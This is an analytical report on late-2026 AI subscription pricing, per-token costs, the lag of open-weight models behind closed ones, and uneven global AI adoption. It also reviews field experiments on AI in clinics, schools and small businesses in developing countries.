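OpenAI, Google and Anthropic charge almost the same prices. Each has a free plan and paid plans at about $20, $100 and $200 a month. Google also has a plan at $4.99, and OpenAI has plans at $8 and $500.

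The table shows the strongest model or main benefit at each price in October and November. It draws on Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, a plan comparison from Anthropic, and three OpenAI help pages: *What is ChatGPT Go?*, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. The prices of OpenAI's cheaper plans come from CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing*, which recorded them on 10 October. Anthropic's prices come from *Choosing a Claude plan* and EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

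| Monthly price | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Unlimited everyday text chats | Flash-Lite | Sonnet |
| $5 to $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | No plan |
| $20 | GPT-6 Astra, only in the agent products Work and Codex | Gemini 4 Argon | Opus, with Fable at an extra charge |
| $100 | GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Fable, for up to half of the weekly limit |
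| $200 | The same with higher limits | The same with higher limits | The same with higher limits |
| $500 | The highest limits and a faster mode | No plan | No plan |

At $100 and above, customers mostly pay for more use. Anthropic's $100 plan allows five times as much use a week as its $20 plan, and its $200 plan allows ten times as much, so there is no discount for buying more. Google does discount heavy use. Its $200 plan allows 20 times as much use as its $20 plan and about 80 times as much as its free one.

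Advertising pays for part of the cheapest plans. According to AI Price Tracker, a third-party site, advertisements first appeared on ChatGPT's free and $8 plans in the United States on 9 February 2026.

Companies can buy plans for each employee. Google's start at $14 a month, and CostBench lists ChatGPT Business at $25, or $125 for a premium seat. Large companies often pay for what they use. In August, Anthropic charged them $20 per employee plus the cost of every token, according to ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*.

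### Why each answer costs money

Every answer takes chip time and electricity, and OpenAI's token prices for large companies give a rough idea of how much that cost varies. OpenAI charges separately for input (the text the model reads), cached input (text it has recently processed and can reuse) and output (the text it writes, including its reasoning). The bill is

cost = *I* × *p*ᵢ + *C* × *p*꜀ + *O* × *p*ₒ

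where *I*, *C* and *O* are the numbers of tokens in millions and each *p* is the price per million. The table applies these prices to two invented jobs. One is a recipe question with 200 tokens of input and 400 of output. The other is an agent that works on a program for hours, with 2 million tokens of new input, 8 million of cached input and half a million of output.

| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
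|---|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $0.10 | $2 | $10 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.01 | $0.20 | $1 |
| Output, per million tokens | $0.50 | $10 | $50 |
| Recipe question | 0.02 cents | 0.4 cents | 2.2 cents |
| Agent job | $0.53 | $10.60 | $53 |

OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than these prices, but the prices show why free users get small models. Someone who asks 300 recipe questions a month would use $6.60 worth of Astra but only about 7 cents' worth of Luna, which advertising could plausibly cover.

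Long conversations cost more than their length suggests, because the model normally has to take account of everything said so far each time it replies. If each exchange adds *m* tokens, the model reads about

*m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens over *n* exchanges. With 500 tokens per exchange, a conversation of 10 exchanges involves reading 27,500 tokens and one of 100 exchanges involves about 2.5 million, or 92 times as many. Caching makes most of this rereading much cheaper but not free.

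This is why many plans no longer limit people to a fixed number of messages. Google's limits depend on how complex a request is, which features it uses and how long the chat has become. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the customer reaches a weekly limit. The five-hour limit spreads demand over the day, and the weekly limit caps the cost of serving each customer.

### Why agents strain a flat fee

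A flat fee works as long as light users pay for heavy ones. Suppose 100 people pay $20 a month each. Ninety-five of them chat occasionally and cost the company $5 each, while five run agents and cost $200 each. The average cost is $14.75, so the plan makes money. If five of the light users start running agents, the average rises to $24.50 and the plan loses money. Raising the fee might not help, because the light users would be the first to leave.

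In September, demand for Astra forced OpenAI to stop selling new $200 plans, even though it had expanded its computing power 9.5-fold since 2023 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). OpenAI's chief product officer said that these subscriptions put the most strain on the system and that pausing them was the least disruptive solution (杨, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra 需求空前*). OpenAI has since reopened the plan.

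The Chinese company Moonshot AI had stopped taking new subscriptions in July, three days after it unveiled its model Kimi K3 (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). In both cases, scarcity rather than price limited access.

The number of customers is now a poor guide to demand. In *需求过大，OpenAI宣布暂停200美元Pro 20X新增订阅，已订用户不受影响*, 鲍 instead multiplies the number of agents running by the number of tasks each one does and the number of tokens each task takes. In one of the article's examples, the number of agents grows by 20% and the demand for tokens by 300%. Each agent would then be using about 3.3 times as many tokens as before, which is plausible when a better model makes people willing to hand over longer jobs.

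Sellers can ration their best model. When Astra came out, OpenAI allowed about half as many messages with it as with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Pixel Magazine's *OpenAI liga o GPT-6 Astra aos planos topo, mas corta nas mensagens* (2026). A $20 subscriber could send between 5 and 45 Astra messages every five hours, depending on how much work each required.

Billing by the token shifts risk from the seller to the customer. A company that pays $53 for each agent job can run as many as it likes, but it may not know in advance what a job will cost. OpenAI offers these customers budgets and limits for individual employees. Some models on its price list require its approval as well as payment. They include Daybreak Red, which it offers under a programme for trusted cybersecurity users, and GPT-6 Rosalind Research, for the life sciences.

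### Who pays

The best evidence on paying customers comes from bank card records. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied 114 billion card transactions by 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. They identified payments to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, from the description on each transaction.

In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers were paying for at least one of the four services, with 2.4% paying OpenAI and 0.5% paying Anthropic. Nearly all subscribers paid $30 a month or less, so very few consumers had plans costing $100 or more. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) gives a similar figure of 3% of households.

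People earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as people earning less than $50,000, a small difference given that they earn at least four times as much. If the income groups in between fall between these two, the share of high earners who pay cannot be much above 5%, so about 95% of people who could easily afford $20 a month were not spending it on AI. People under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people.

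For most Americans, then, price is probably not the main obstacle. They may find the free plans good enough, or have no use for more. This weakens the access-limit view as an explanation of personal use in rich countries. It matters less for predictions about AGI, because people who see no reason to pay for a better chatbot might well pay for something that could do their jobs.

Egan and colleagues left out free plans and workplace use. An engineer whose employer spends thousands of dollars a month on agents counts as a non-payer unless she also has her own subscription. Leaving out workplace use matters more as companies become bigger customers. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 but 60% at the beginning of 2026. They brought in only about 20% of Anthropic's. The study may also miss people who subscribe through an app store, if their card statements show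 only a payment to Apple. It ends in April, before the release of Fable 5 and Astra.

### Whether competition will keep prices down

Depending on the provider, only 20% to 45% of subscribers were still paying a year later, a lower rate than for many other subscriptions. If people cancelled at a steady rate, a provider would lose 6% to 13% of its subscribers every month. Subscribers also switched providers more around the release of major models.

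Egan and colleagues used this behaviour to estimate a model of consumer demand. The model separates how much each person values AI in general from how much they prefer a particular company, and estimates how much a second subscription is worth to someone who already has one. People differed greatly in how much they valued AI but had only weak preferences between companies. They were sensitive to price and increasingly treated the services as substitutes. Fewer people subscribed to several at once as the services became more alike in what they could do.

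A textbook formula shows why this helps consumers. If each extra customer costs a company *c*, its most profitable price is

*p* = *c* × ε / (ε − 1)

where ε is the percentage of customers it would lose by raising its price by 1%. With a cost of $10 and an ε of 2, the best price is $20. If rivals become closer substitutes and ε rises to 5, it falls to $12.50. Someone to whom the service is worth $50 a month then keeps $37.50 of that value instead of $30. Egan and colleagues expect consumers to end up with a large share of the gain for this reason. They make an exception for a company whose models become much better than anyone else's.

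The price changes of 2026 mostly fit their forecast. In May, Google cut the price of its top plan from $250 to $200, matching its rivals. PhoneArena's *Google just shook up its AI plans* called the cut "less a gift and more a correction". Google AI Plus cost $7.99 in May, according to TaxHeal's *Google AI Subscriptions 2026*, and $4.99 by mid-November. In September, OpenAI told subscribers to its $200 plan that it would reduce their allowance, then cancelled the reduction and doubled the allowances on its $100 and $500 plans.

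But the three companies still charge $20 for their main plan, and they compete over what it includes. That makes prices hard to compare. PhoneArena points out that when limits depend on "complexity", a company could quietly reduce them without changing the price.

Competition also cannot hold prices below cost for long. It can stop a company from charging $20 for a service that costs $5 to provide, but only better chips or more efficient models can make a $53 agent job cheap. The forecast also depends on several companies offering similar models to the same customers, so lengthy restrictions on releases, which Leicht expects, would undermine it.

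### The same plan in three countries

A price that deters few Americans may be too high elsewhere. World Bank figures for 2024 put annual output per person at about $85,800 in the United States, $2,700 in India and $1,100 in Nigeria. The table converts these to monthly amounts and compares them with the plans' dollar prices. It also shows how much working time a $20 plan would have to save to pay for itself, assuming a month has 160 working hours and each hour is worth 1/160 of the monthly amount.

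| | United States | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person per month | $7,150 | $225 | $92 |
| $20 plan as a share of that | 0.3% | 9% | 22% |
| $200 plan as a share of that | 2.8% | 89% | 220% |
| Time a $20 plan must save each month | 27 minutes | 14 hours | 35 hours |

Output per person is higher than a typical person's income, because it includes company profits and because the rich raise the average. For most people in all three countries, a subscription therefore takes a larger share of their income than of output per person. The share is smaller for the people most likely to want a subscription, such as a programmer in Lagos whose foreign clients pay in dollars.

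Cheaper local plans make access more affordable. TaxHeal lists Google AI Plus at ₹399 a month in India, which is about $4.40 at 90 rupees to the dollar, or 2% of the monthly figure for India. OpenAI also adjusts the price of its $8 plan in some countries, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Go*. For the strongest models, however, *Google's new AI subscription plans explained* (2026), a guide from the African technology outlet TechCabal, lists Google's top two plans at $100 and $200, the same as in the United States. OpenAI charges in dollars in all but a limited set of countries, so a fall in the local currency immediately makes its plans more expensive.

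Sellers can cut prices in poor countries only so far, because computing costs much the same wherever the customer lives. To take the same share of income in India as a $20 plan takes in the United States, a plan would have to cost about 63 cents. At OpenAI's token prices, 300 short questions a month would use 7 cents' worth of Luna, a small model, but $1.32 worth of Sol, a strong one. A 63-cent plan could therefore offer plenty of use of a small model, but not of a strong one. This is a reason to expect free and cheap plans with small models to be normal in poor countries for as long as strong models need so much computing.

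### How quickly a given ability becomes cheap

An optimist can answer that today's expensive model will soon be cheap. Genewein and colleagues' trends, for example, imply that the cost of a given AI task falls about fourfold a year, so the $53 agent job would cost about $13 after one year and $3 after two.

Some recent prices have fallen at least that fast. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about seven weeks after OpenAI released Astra. Kimi scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 53 for Astra, and its tokens cost a fifth as much (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. But models with similar scores may use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so a fivefold difference in token prices may not carry over to the total bill.

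Buyers can also choose mid-priced models, which offer 90% of the best models' capability at a sixth of the cost, according to *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026). That is good value for a simple request such as a recipe, but it may be poor value for a long job, because small differences in reliability compound with each step. If the best model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a ten-step job without a mistake 90% of the time. A model that is 90% as reliable at each step does so only 32% of the time.

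Open-weight models put further pressure on prices, since any company with enough chips can run them and sell access. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far they trail the best closed models, which companies sell without releasing the weights. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

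The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model, so any single figure depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and Moonshot had planned to publish its weights by 27 July, 100 days before K3.1 Pro's. If Moonshot kept to that date and nobody else released a better open-weight model in between, the lag reached 195 days before falling to 64.

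Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. If makers of open-weight models do this more than others, the three-month estimate is too short.

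Few people could run such a model themselves. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model's predecessor has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, about 90 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Most people will rent the model from a company that can run it. Open weights give them lower prices and a choice of sellers, but they still have to pay.

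### Why the best results can still cost more

The price of OpenAI's top personal plan supports the opposite claim, that the best results keep getting more expensive. The top plan cost $20 a month until December 2024, when OpenAI introduced a $200 plan, and it now costs $500. That plan includes a mode called Ultrafast, which uses up the allowance at eight times the normal rate.

Hard problems also take more tokens. A model can reason for longer before it answers, which, OpenAI notes, can raise the total cost even though the price per token stays the same. Or the user can run it many times and keep the best result. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of solving the problem, and the user can recognise a correct answer, then *k* attempts succeed with probability

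1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

Suppose *q* is 20% and each attempt costs $53. Ten attempts cost $530 and give an 89% chance of at least one success. Another ten cost a further $530 and raise that chance to 99%. This method suits mathematics and software, where people can easily check answers, so a large budget helps most in the fields where AI has done best.

Both claims can be true because they concern different purchases. The optimist is describing the price of a fixed job, such as checking a lease, which needs about the same number of tokens every year while each token gets cheaper. The other claim is about the price of the best result available, and buyers who want the best switch to the newest model and give it longer jobs. If the cost of a given amount of AI work fell to a quarter each year but the hardest jobs needed ten times as much of it, those jobs would cost 2.5 times as much each year. Total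 spending can also rise while prices fall. Martindale reports that token use has grown 25-fold, so even if every buyer had moved to a model at a sixth of the price, they would be spending about four times as much as before.

The rising bill matters most where only relative ability counts, as in a patent case, because both sides may just buy more tokens as they get cheaper.

### What a free user lacked in late 2026

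In late November, Claude's free plan included Sonnet but not Opus or Fable, Anthropic's two strongest model families. It also lacked the Research feature and Claude Code, which writes and runs programs. Google's free plan included Deep Research, which searches many sources and writes a report, but ran it on a small model. ChatGPT's free plan allowed unlimited chat but not the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the $8 plan also lacked. On all three services, free users were at the greatest disadvantage in long or difficult work and at much less of one in ordinary questions.

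Raschka's three months is how long it takes other companies to be able to run a model as good as the frontier was. Free users may wait longer, since someone also has to make the model cheap enough to give away. They also face limits unrelated to the model's intelligence. In June, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a limit of about 12 pages on the text a free user could submit to the standard model. A tenant could have submitted a two-page eviction notice whole, but would have had to split a 200-page case file into 17 parts, which the model could not have read together.

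## How widely and how deeply AI is used

User totals measure AI's reach, the share of people who use it at all. They include both a tenant who splits a court file into 17 pieces to fit a free chatbot's limit and an engineer who runs agents all day. The totals are a poor measure of depth, meaning what people use AI for and how much of their work it affects, and they don't measure benefit, meaning what changes as a result. A nurse who asks a chatbot about one drug dose a month adds to reach. If she consults it about every patient, her use is deep, but it is beneficial only if her patients get better care.

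### How many people use AI

*DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September. Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by late October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, October 2026). Adding the two totals would be misleading, because many people use both services and a monthly count includes people who open the app only once in the month.

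OpenAI reached one billion weekly users later than it had planned. ChatGPT had 900 million in late February, and CTV News attributes the slow growth over the following months to stronger competition. An article in The Information at the end of July put the delay at seven months. A rise from about 1 billion to 1.2 billion in the next two months would be very fast. Part of it may come from counting more products, since OpenAI did not specify which ones the new total covers when it announced the figure.

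Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). That is roughly 1 billion of the 5.3 billion or so people in that age group, fewer than the number of users OpenAI alone reported three months later. Children, pensioners and people with two accounts could explain part of the difference, but Microsoft's method also misses some use. It extrapolates from activity on Microsoft's own platforms to whole populations. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), the estimate covers only selected websites and apps, leaves out AI built into other software, and relies on limited data for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

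Surveys give higher figures. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2025. Microsoft's figure for the United States was 31.3% several months later. Someone who has tried a chatbot twice on a phone will say yes to a survey but may not be recorded on Microsoft's platforms. Microsoft's data are therefore more useful for comparing countries and quarters than for measuring how many people use AI.

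### Gaps between countries

Microsoft divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with the second-quarter figures from IT之家.

| Share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
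|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Difference in percentage points | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North's rate divided by South's | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft calls this a widening divide, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between use in the North and the South has hardly moved. In the latest quarter, use grew by a slightly larger percentage in the South than in the North. At 0.8 percentage points a quarter, the South would need about four years to reach the North's present level. A restricted release delays access to a new model by weeks or months, so for most people in poor countries the slow spread of AI matters far more than whether Anthropic holds back its newest system.

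Most users nevertheless live in the South. Microsoft's averages imply that the South has about four-fifths of the world's working-age people and therefore about two-thirds of the users. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) found that middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025.

The gap looks much larger when measured by how often people use AI. In May 2025, ChatGPT visits per internet user in high-income countries were nearly 50 times those in low-income countries, eight times those in lower-middle-income countries and three times those in upper-middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. These ratios cover only internet users, so a lack of internet connections can't explain them, but slow connections, expensive data, older phones and weak support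 for local languages might. Microsoft's ratio of 1.8 is much smaller because it counts each person once, however often they use AI, and because the Global South includes many middle-income countries.

Microsoft's data on AI use are worst for the poorest places. Microsoft lacks enough data for many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, so it gives them the regional average (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026). If a government there doubled its country's use of AI, the country's figure might not visibly change.

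Income explains only part of these gaps. In the second quarter 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, according to a September report on Microsoft's figures by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0%. Microsoft covered 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Yet output per person is about $50,000 in the Emirates and $85,800 in the United States. South Korea, which is poorer than either, rose 3.5 percentage points in one quarter to 40.6%.

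Anthropic separately compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age people. In its September 2025 report, Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of working-age people and Nigeria's was 0.2 times, a 23-fold difference per person. The gap between countries has since grown a little. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. These figures cover one company's customers, many of them programmers, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Russia.

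In January, Anthropic wrote that GDP per person explained these differences in AI use well. A blog post, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), disputes both that claim and a Financial Times headline that said rich countries' greater use of AI risked deepening inequality. The criticism of the headline is fair, because a correlation between income and use doesn't show that using AI makes a country richer. If people mostly ask for recipes, a large gap in use might cause only a small gap in income.

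### Why AI spread faster than computers

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in human history, ahead of the internet, the personal computer and the smartphone, because more than 1.2 billion people had used it in under three years. Bick and colleagues found that generative AI had reached 55% of US adults under 65 about three years after its first mass-market product, compared with about 20% for personal computers and 30% for the internet at the same stage.

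The comparison favors AI, because anyone who already owned a phone or computer could use ChatGPT for free. A family that wanted a personal computer in 1984 had to spend a month's wages or more on a machine with few uses at home. A comparison with other free services is fairer, and ChatGPT still grew quickly by that standard. Facebook took more than eight years to reach a billion monthly users, while OpenAI had a billion weekly users in less than four.

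Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in the AI economy, according to Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025). The spread of AI will probably slow among people without reliable electricity, a data connection or a suitable device, because it can reach them only as fast as those things do.

### How American farms got electricity

A government can close such a gap, though it takes time, as it did for the American farms that utilities neglected in the 1930s. In 1935 President Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration. It first hoped private utilities would borrow its money and build the lines, but few were interested. Farmers instead formed cooperatives, which borrowed from the government at low interest, built the lines, bought power wholesale and repaid the loans from members' bills.

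Two changes made this affordable. The agency's engineers standardised the equipment and spaced the poles further apart, which cut the cost of a mile of line by roughly half. Cooperatives also signed up nearly everyone along a route, while the utilities tended to serve only the most profitable farms. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940, nearly 80% by 1950 and more than 90% by the mid-1950s.

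Connecting homes to electricity changed little by itself. Many families bought only a few lamps, a radio and an iron, and used so little power that their cooperatives struggled to cover costs. To get families to use more electricity, the agency also lent money for wiring and plumbing, and sent a travelling show around the country to demonstrate electric stoves and milking machines.

The parallel with AI is closest for infrastructure. A government can finance power lines, mobile masts and cheap devices once, and users can repay it over decades. The parallel is weaker for AI itself. A new line delivered electricity as good as the city's, but a country that secures access to this year's model may be behind again next year. Each long AI job also uses expensive computing, so someone has to keep paying after the connection is in place.

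The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* makes a forecast similar to Amodei's, that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, according to Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). The Bank's condition is that governments act swiftly to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality. The United States took about twenty years to wire its farms, even with a well-funded federal agency and technology that was already fifty years old. Poor countries can put up a mobile mast faster than a power line, and solar panels help where there is no grid. But skills and institutions usually take longer to improve than wiring takes to install, so the condition is harder to meet than the forecast suggests.

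### What people do with AI

Most use is personal and fairly light. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a large sample of messages from consumer accounts and found that 73% were unrelated to paid work by June 2025, up from 53% a year earlier. Nearly 80% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Only about 4% of messages concerned programming. About 700 million people were then sending 18 billion messages a week, an average of fewer than four a day each.

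Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's consumer site in February 2026, according to Anthropic, although these occupations employ only about 4% of American workers. But people were increasingly using Claude for everyday matters, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November and February. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% over the same period, partly because many students were on holiday. The average task also became slightly less valuable, measured by the wages of people who normally do it, as new users asked about things like sports results and the weather.

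People use Claude in many occupations, but only lightly. For about 49% of occupations, Anthropic had seen people use Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, and that share barely changed over three months. A task counts once it shows up in the data, even if 99% of the people in that occupation never use AI for it. The share measures how many kinds of work AI can help with, so it could stop rising while use within each occupation grew tenfold.

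Anthropic's next report, Anthropic (2026), published in June, looked at what people got from each conversation in its chat and office products. Explanations were the most common result, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. In work conversations, documents were the most common, at 20%. Tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as tasks from the worst-paid third. This fits the idea that heavy users gain more when tokens get cheaper. However, Anthropic inferred each occupation from the task, so it would count a teacher who builds a website as a web developer.

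The report also shows that people gave far fewer instructions when they used an agent to write an article. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with a single human instruction in Claude Code. The report doesn't compare the quality of the articles. Claude Code sessions also ran on Anthropic's Opus models 54% of the time, compared with 10% of chats.

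Practice with AI may matter as well as access to it. People who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded in about 5 percentage points more of their conversations than newer users did, and 3 to 4 points more after Anthropic adjusted for the task and other differences. If practice explains the gap, a country or company that starts late will be behind even after it gets the same models. But people who didn't find Claude useful had probably stopped using it before six months, and Anthropic used Claude to judge which conversations succeeded. Separating learning from selection would require a trial that assigns access at random.

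### Deeper use in poorer countries

In countries where few people use AI, those who do often use it more intensively. According to the summary in *Anthropic Economic Index report*, coding made up more than half of Claude use in India but about a third worldwide. People in low-use countries also more often handed over a whole task instead of working through it with Claude, even when Anthropic compared similar tasks.

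The most likely reason is that early users differ from later ones. In a country where 2% of people use Claude, the users may be mostly programmers with foreign clients, while users in Singapore include people planning a holiday. If so, depth of use would fall as more people adopt AI, and this would be a sign of progress. Another possibility is that people in poor countries hand over whole tasks because they lack the time, training or colleagues to check the work, which would expose them to more of AI's mistakes.

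In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people in richer countries put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in poorer countries did. That may be because workers in poorer countries more often do tasks that AI can take over completely. The survey is limited evidence because its sample is far from typical. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, and only 12% were women.

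Hours of use are a better measure of depth than the number of messages. Bick and colleagues estimated that Americans spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. More than half of adults had used it by then.

### How many firms use it

Official surveys of firms show lower adoption than surveys of people. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of companies about AI every two weeks. In mid-2025 about 9% said they had used it to produce goods or services. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the figure was about 18% around the end of the year. Much of that increase comes from the new wording. A hotel that answers complaints with ChatGPT, for example, would probably have said no to the old question and yes to the new one.

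In the European Union, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to the statistical office Eurostat. About 55% of large firms used it, compared with 17% of small ones, and national rates ranged from 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Firms across the EU's single market can buy the same AI subscriptions at similar prices, so the gap between Denmark and Romania is good evidence that skills, management and the kind of business matter a great deal even where access is nearly equal.

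These surveys measure how many firms use AI rather than how much of their work involves it, so a bank that has rebuilt its loan department around AI counts the same as a bakery that uses it to write advertisements. They can also miss employees who use AI without telling anyone, as many doctors do. But such use rarely changes how an organisation works, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large gains to come from those changes. An accountant who secretly drafts letters with ChatGPT may go home earlier without her firm taking on any more clients.

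### What happened when people got AI

Experiments can show the benefit of AI directly by giving it to some people and comparing them with people without it. Researchers have run several in places where experts are scarce, which is where AI should matter most according to the access-limit view.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The tool checked clinicians' notes in the background and warned them only when it found a possible mistake. The study covered 39,849 patient visits, some with the tool and some without. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of these visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

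That is a substantial improvement in clinicians' decisions for a cheap addition to ordinary care, but the study did not clearly show that patients' health improved. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients later said they felt no better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. Most people who visit such a clinic recover anyway, so even a real improvement in treatment is hard to detect from how they feel a week later. OpenAI helped to run the study. Clinicians ignored many of the AI's warnings at first, and Penda had to coach them to respond. The people who gained least were those whose clinicians kept ignoring the warnings and those who never reach a clinic that keeps computer records.

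*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI tutoring in Edo State, Nigeria. Several hundred pupils in their first year of senior secondary school could attend two after-school sessions a week for six weeks, where they practised English with Microsoft's Copilot under a teacher's guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who had no sessions, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Girls and pupils who already did well gained most.

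The study equates the overall result with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. That figure is large partly because pupils in such schools usually learn little in a year. The result also combines the effect of AI with that of about 18 extra hours of supervised study. A trial in which a comparison group spent the same hours with a teacher and a textbook would show how much the AI added.

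Whether AI helps pupils learn can depend on how their school uses it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani et al. (2025) gave GPT-4 to nearly a thousand secondary pupils in Turkey for mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without one, but did 17% worse in an exam taken without AI. Many had just asked the chatbot for the answers. A version that gave hints avoided most of this harm, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised without AI.

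Evidence from small businesses in Kenya suggests that access to AI is not enough to help everyone who uses it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) followed 640 entrepreneurs for five months. Half got a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, and half got a standard written guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing well did about 15% better, while those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The struggling owners used the adviser just as willingly, but asked it about harder problems.

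The business owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow, while Penda's clinicians only had to respond to a specific warning. That difference may explain why the clinics saw a clear average gain and the businesses did not. It suggests that people with little expertise benefit most from AI built into a well-designed service, and someone has to build, test and maintain that service in each place. GPT-4 is now very old, and a better model might give struggling businesses advice that works and identify when a shop's location is the problem.

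Even the best of these results fall far short of what the panacea view promises. The 16% fall in diagnostic errors in Nairobi is a worthwhile improvement in existing care, but it did not include a cure for any previously incurable disease. The experiments are evidence of how quickly AI can spread known expertise to people who lack it, but not of how quickly it can add to that expertise.

### Why American growth rose before productivity did

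The US economy grew at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1% over the three months, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026). The AI build-out was driving business investment, which, along with consumer spending, had led the government to raise its growth estimate.

Output per hour matches Jones and Tonetti's model more closely than a single quarter's total output does, because they simulate growth that comes from better machines doing more tasks, while the total also reflects population, consumer confidence and building work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. That is better than in the 2010s but about equal to the average since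 1947. So far the productivity data look like the slower scenario, in which growth stays close to its historical rate for decades, although the quarterly total at first sight resembles the faster one, in which growth starts between 4.2% and 4.7% a year.

Investment can raise growth before anyone uses the result, because national accounts include spending on a new data centre as output while it is going up. The direct contribution to growth is roughly

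(Δ*I* − Δ*M*) / *Y*

where Δ*I* is the rise in investment since the year before, Δ*M* is the rise in imports that goes with it, and *Y* is the size of the economy. Suppose companies spend $300 billion more on American data centres than they did last year, and half of the increase goes on imported chips. In an economy of about $31 trillion, the other $150 billion adds half a percentage point to growth, even if the buildings have yet to answer a single question.

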